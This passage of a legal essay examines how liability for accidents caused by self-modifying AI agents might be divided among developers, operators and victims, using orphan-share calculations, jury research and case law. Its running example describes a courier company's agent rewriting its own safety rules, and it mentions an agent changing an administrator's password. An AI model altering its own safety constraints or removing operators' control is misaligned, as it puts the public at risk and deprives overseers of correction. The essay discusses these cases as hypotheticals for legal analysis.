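Strict liability and insurance would do little to close the responsibility gap. The careful manager's company and the careless manager's company would pay the same compensation for the same broken leg, so the payment would not show which manager had read the edits. Strict liability might even make this harder to discover, because a claimant who doesn't need to prove carelessness has less reason to ask for evidence of it, and an insurer that expects to lose may settle before anyone gives evidence in court. Insurers do investigate when they hope to recover money from another company, but they have no general duty to tell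 the victim what they learn.

Under Kiener's strict answerability, the company would also owe the injured person an explanation. Legislators could add this duty to a compensation scheme by requiring the company to give the injured person the relevant part of its modification log when it pays. The resident would then learn that the manager had checked both edits, and the cyclist would learn that nobody had opened the file.

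## Should liability shift between the parties as the system changes?

Under most of the strict liability proposals, the same party pays however much the system has changed. *Adaptive liability* would instead adjust each party's share as the system, or control over it, changes. This is attractive because different people influence a self-modifying system at different times. When the courier company bought its agent, the software company had written every rule. A year later, the rules also reflect the courier's settings, its delivery records and hundreds of edits the agent made itself.

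Writers propose at least four rules. A party's share of liability could depend on its actual control over the system, or on how much it added to the risk. The parties' duties could become stricter as the system drifts. Liability could also stay with the developer throughout, which is an alternative to shifting shares, although some proposals combine the two.

### Who proposes what

In a Stanford Law School blog post with notes added in 2019, Eran Kahana proposes *iterative liability*, which moves away from the original developer as a system goes through more versions. Kahana argues that the developer gradually loses the ability to foresee what the system will do, and that holding the developer liable for every version would discourage innovation. Kahana links this to a scale of AI capability, on which a Level D system can reprogram any part of its own behaviour and create other programs without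 human help. Businesses that buy such systems would have to accept the risk. Kahana is less sure about consumers, such as a patient with an AI implant, who may not understand what they are accepting.

The post gives no formula for how fast liability shifts, and the number of versions would be a poor measure. Many of the edits Bau Lab counted were to essays and daily logs, so if liability shifted with each version, a developer could shed it through harmless changes. The argument from foresight is also weak, because a developer can predict that an agent may drop a rule without knowing which one.

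It is also unclear who should take on liability that shifts away from the developer. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that tort law on AI depends on how much control the user had and how much the developer could foresee, and argues that adaptive systems weaken both. If so, no other party gains the control that the developer loses.

Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, offers a more exact way to divide a loss. Courts normally make a defendant pay for all of a loss or none of it. Kaiserman, a philosopher, argues that defendants should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing it. One example is a crash that results from a drunk driver and a rainstorm. Suppose the drunkenness would have made a crash 90% likely on its own, and the rain 20% likely. According to the published correction to *Partial Liability*, the driver's contribution is then

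0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

and the rain's is 0.18. The driver would pay 82% of the loss. Nobody can sue the rain, so the victim would bear the rest.

Morales applies this theory to AI in *When Machines Break the Law*. Auditors would run simulations on a system's logs and assign shares of liability to datasets, algorithms, human operators and the AI system itself. A public registry would record who was behind each system. Morales does not calculate the shares for any actual accident. A dataset cannot pay compensation, and an AI system could do so only if the law required someone to give it money, so the victim might receive nothing for some of these shares.

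Waydell Carvalho starts from a different problem, regulation's assumption that a system will keep working as it did on release. Carvalho's CARG framework combines oversight while the system runs, risk categories that change with it, reassessment triggered by drift, and "persistent liability". The paper's abstract presents these as modules of an architecture but does not specify who would bear the persistent liability or how much drift would trigger a reassessment.

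This kind of trigger needs a good measure of drift. The courier's agent changed two rules in a short text file, so a count of altered words would barely have registered the change, but a test of how often vans entered school streets would have detected it. Nannini and colleagues cite research that found drift is measurable but uneven, in ways that current monitoring isn't designed to detect.

Mirshekari and Zargari (2026), in *Civil Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar idea called hybrid liability, which has at least three tiers. The lowest tier would cover transparent, low-risk and closely supervised systems and require claimants to prove fault, while the next would impose strict liability. The courier's agent might start in the lowest tier and move up when the manager stopped reading its edits. Losing control would then increase the courier's liability, whereas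 a rule that tied liability only to control would reduce it.

Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the clearest example of fixed liability, the original developer remains liable even if a model rewrites its own weights. Liability can also be fixed on a party other than the developer. Tran includes "liability channeling" among the principles that AI law might borrow from other fields. International nuclear conventions, for example, make the operator of a power plant liable regardless of who supplied the part that failed.

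No legislature or court appears to have adopted any of these proposals for self-modifying AI. Only one of them, the model bill, has detailed legal wording.

### Dividing a loss of €1 million

Suppose the crash on the replayed morning caused a loss of €1 million. The risk, as before, was 1% with the baseline version, 10% with the operator's settings and 30% after the agent's own edits. If the parties share the loss according to the risk that each added, the result is:

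- developer: 1/30 of the loss, or about €33,000
- operator: 9/30, or €300,000
- the agent's edits: 20/30, or about €667,000

The agent cannot pay, so the last amount is an *orphan share*, the part of a loss that cannot be assigned to any party able to pay. This share is the size of the liability gap, and the victim recovers only a third of the loss.

This rule also gives neither company a reason to control the edits. Over 100 such mornings with the operator's settings alone, there would be about ten accidents, costing €10 million. The developer would pay €1 million and the operator €9 million. After the agent's edits, there would be about 30 accidents, costing €30 million, but each company would still pay the same amount, so the victims would bear the extra €20 million.

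A legislature could assign the orphan share in several ways. In the table, each company owes the victim only its own share, except in the row for joint liability. Under joint liability, the victim can claim the full loss from either company, and the companies then split it one to nine, in proportion to the risk each added.

| Who bears the orphan share | Developer's share | Operator's share | Victim's share | What the victim receives if the operator has only €100,000 |
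|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | €33,000 | €967,000 | €0 | €133,000 |
| The developer | €700,000 | €300,000 | €0 | €800,000 |
| Both, jointly | €100,000 | €900,000 | €0 | €1,000,000 |
| The victim | €33,000 | €300,000 | €667,000 | €133,000 |

Giving the orphan share to the operator suits the original courier case, because the company let the agent edit its rules and could have read the file. Over 100 mornings the company would pay €29 million instead of €9 million, which gives it a strong reason to check the file. But if the operator can't pay the orphan share, the victim still bears that loss. The rule also seems unfair if the agent changed its weights, or if the software gave the operator no way to inspect or block a change.

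If the developer bears the orphan share, the victim will usually get more, and the developer has a reason to design safer self-editing. But the operator pays €9 million over the 100 mornings whatever the agent writes, so it gains nothing by reading the agent's edits.

Joint liability protects the victim as long as one of the companies can pay. Each company's payments also triple when the edits triple the number of accidents. But a developer that added one percentage point of risk might have to pay €900,000 because its customer is nearly bankrupt.

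Kaiserman's principle appears to leave the orphan share with the victim, as it does the rain's share. But rain is a poor comparison for the courier case, because the operator gave the agent permission to edit its safety rules. If giving that permission was itself careless, the operator's share is 29/30, the 97% from the replay, and no orphan share remains. The orphan share is much harder to remove when the permission was reasonable and the operator took care.

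American juries may create an orphan share without any formula. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases about harm from generative AI. Of these participants, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of their cases. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

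In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, some of its share went to the user or the victim rather than all of it to the company, and in 40 of them the victim's share grew. Some of this was rescaling, in which everyone else's percentage rises proportionally when the AI system's share is removed. After allowing for that, the user or victim still took on more blame in 27% of the answers. None of the cases concerned self-modification, which might make people more inclined to blame the machine. A cyclist who was slightly at fault for riding without lights could therefore lose compensation because of a rule that an agent wrote for itself.

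### Objections and replies

A company wants to know its liability before an accident, which is difficult if its share of the liability changes every night. In the example, the developer's share of a loss falls from 10% to about 3% when the agent edits its rules, although the developer may not know about the edit. Insurers would find it hard to price coverage for such a share.

Default shares of liability would help. A statute could, for instance, assign a quarter of each loss to the developer and three-quarters to the operator unless one of them proved that this split was clearly wrong. But a developer who locked the safety rules well would pay as much as one who didn't lock them at all. The law could allow departures for a few easily proved facts, such as whether the safety rules were locked, who switched on self-editing and who approved the change.

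Without defaults, the companies could argue for years about the shares, because these depend on the order in which an investigator adds the causes. Suppose another test finds that the agent's edits would have raised the risk from 1% to 12% without the operator's settings. If the investigator adds the edits first, they account for 11 points and the settings for 18. The operator's share then doubles to €600,000, and the orphan share falls to €367,000, although the evidence about the accident is the same. Averaging the two orders, a method that economists call the Shapley value, gives the operator €450,000. This is a reasonable compromise, but the operator would have reason to oppose it because it would pay €150,000 more than under the original order.

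Under joint liability, the victim is paid first, and the defendants then resolve this dispute by recovering from each other. They can also agree on their shares by contract in advance. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for companies and users that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Jurors might invent fault in a rich company to make sure the victim is paid. In the researchers' experiment, telling participants about rules of this kind seldom moved anyone across a threshold that affected compensation. This result is encouraging, but the participants were not deciding a real person's case.

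More seriously, dividing liability according to control rewards a company for giving up control. Kolt notes the concern that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. If the courier's share depended on how closely it supervised the agent, the manager could reduce that share by never opening the file.

Liability should take into account the control a company could have used, even if it did not use it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an operator that can still configure, restrict and stop an agent probably has control in the sense that matters for an employer's liability. If a company gives those powers away, for example by letting the agent change the administrator's password, a court can judge that decision instead. Kolt suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to remedy it. The second question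 would protect victims but could make a large developer pay for a small customer's carelessness, so it is better suited to deciding who pays the victim first than who bears the final loss.

Every approach except fixed liability also depends on logs. If nobody kept the earlier versions of the system, an investigator cannot tell whether the operator's settings added nine points of risk or twenty-nine, and a company that expects a large share of the liability benefits from the missing records. Nannini and colleagues think developers should number the versions of an agent's running state, including its memory, much as they do for program code. Default shares can apply where records are missing, but they should be less favourable to a party that could easily have kept the records and didn't.

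A *safe harbour* protects people who follow a specified procedure. A company that tested a change and approved it properly could keep its default share of liability even if the change later contributed to an accident. That would reduce uncertainty and reward testing. But the protection should apply only to how defendants divide liability among themselves, not to the victim's claim. The manager had read and approved both edits that led to the runaway trolley, so a complete safe harbour would leave the injured resident with nothing, even under strict liability.

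### What existing law already does

Courts have long dealt with workers who pass from one company's control to another's. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver under a contract that described the driver as the hirer's employee. The House of Lords still held the authority liable for the driver's carelessness, because the hirer could tell the driver what to move but not how to work the crane. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), two companies were both entitled to control a worker who flooded a factory. The Court of Appeal held both liable and divided the loss equally.

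An AI agent is not an employee, but these cases are still a useful analogy. The courier decides what the agent should deliver, while the software company largely decides how the agent learns. The crane case suggests that the software company shouldn't escape liability merely because its customer gave the orders.

English judges have also tried dividing liability by risk. *Barker v Corus* (2006) concerned workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords held each employer liable only for its contribution to the risk, so victims could not recover the shares owed by employers that had gone out of business. Parliament faced much the same choice as the one in the table above, and within three months it reversed the decision for mesothelioma and imposed joint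 liability, making each responsible employer liable for the whole loss.

When a party cannot pay its share, American courts and statutes often divide that share using the proportional method in the table. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which a California appeal court increased the shares of two solvent defendants from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. An injured person who was partly at fault may also have to bear part of the unpaid share. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, another California case, the court assigned two-thirds of an insolvent defendant's share to an injured driver who was twice as much at fault as the remaining defendant.

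Colorado has a new statute on dividing fault between developers and deployers. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, says the rule applies to claims of unlawful discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Each party's share of liability will depend on its relative fault, and developers will generally not be liable when a deployer uses a system outside its intended or documented use. Some contract terms that shift liability for discrimination will be void. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* adds that the statute creates no joint liability beyond what existing law allows.

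Dividing fault has an advantage over dividing risk because an AI system cannot be at fault. The shares of the people and companies therefore add up to 100%, and the agent's edits leave no orphan share unless a defendant cannot pay. But the Colorado law has the same weakness as the EU rule on people who substantially modify a product. A modifier becomes a developer under the Colorado law only by making a deliberate change, and no person would have made one if a recruitment agent rewrote its own selection rules.

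A new framework could therefore add fairly little to existing law. English courts can already divide a loss between defendants according to what is just and equitable, and the EU's product liability directive allows a victim to claim the full amount from any liable company. But these laws have no rule for deciding which party an agent's own edit should be attributed to. A legislature could treat the edit as the act of every party that had the power to prevent it, make those parties jointly liable to the victim, and set default shares for dividing the loss between them afterwards. In the courier's case, the software company could have locked the rules and the courier could have read them, so the cyclist could claim the whole loss from either.

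Duties that become stricter as the system drifts would also be new, and might prevent some accidents instead of only dividing their cost. For example, a company might have to repeat its safety tests or switch off self-editing once the measured risk had doubled. In the €1 million example, the operator's settings would have triggered this duty before the agent changed anything.

Whether anyone is liable is a separate question from how to divide liability. If the law requires fault and both companies were careful, as in the trolley case, there is no liability to divide.
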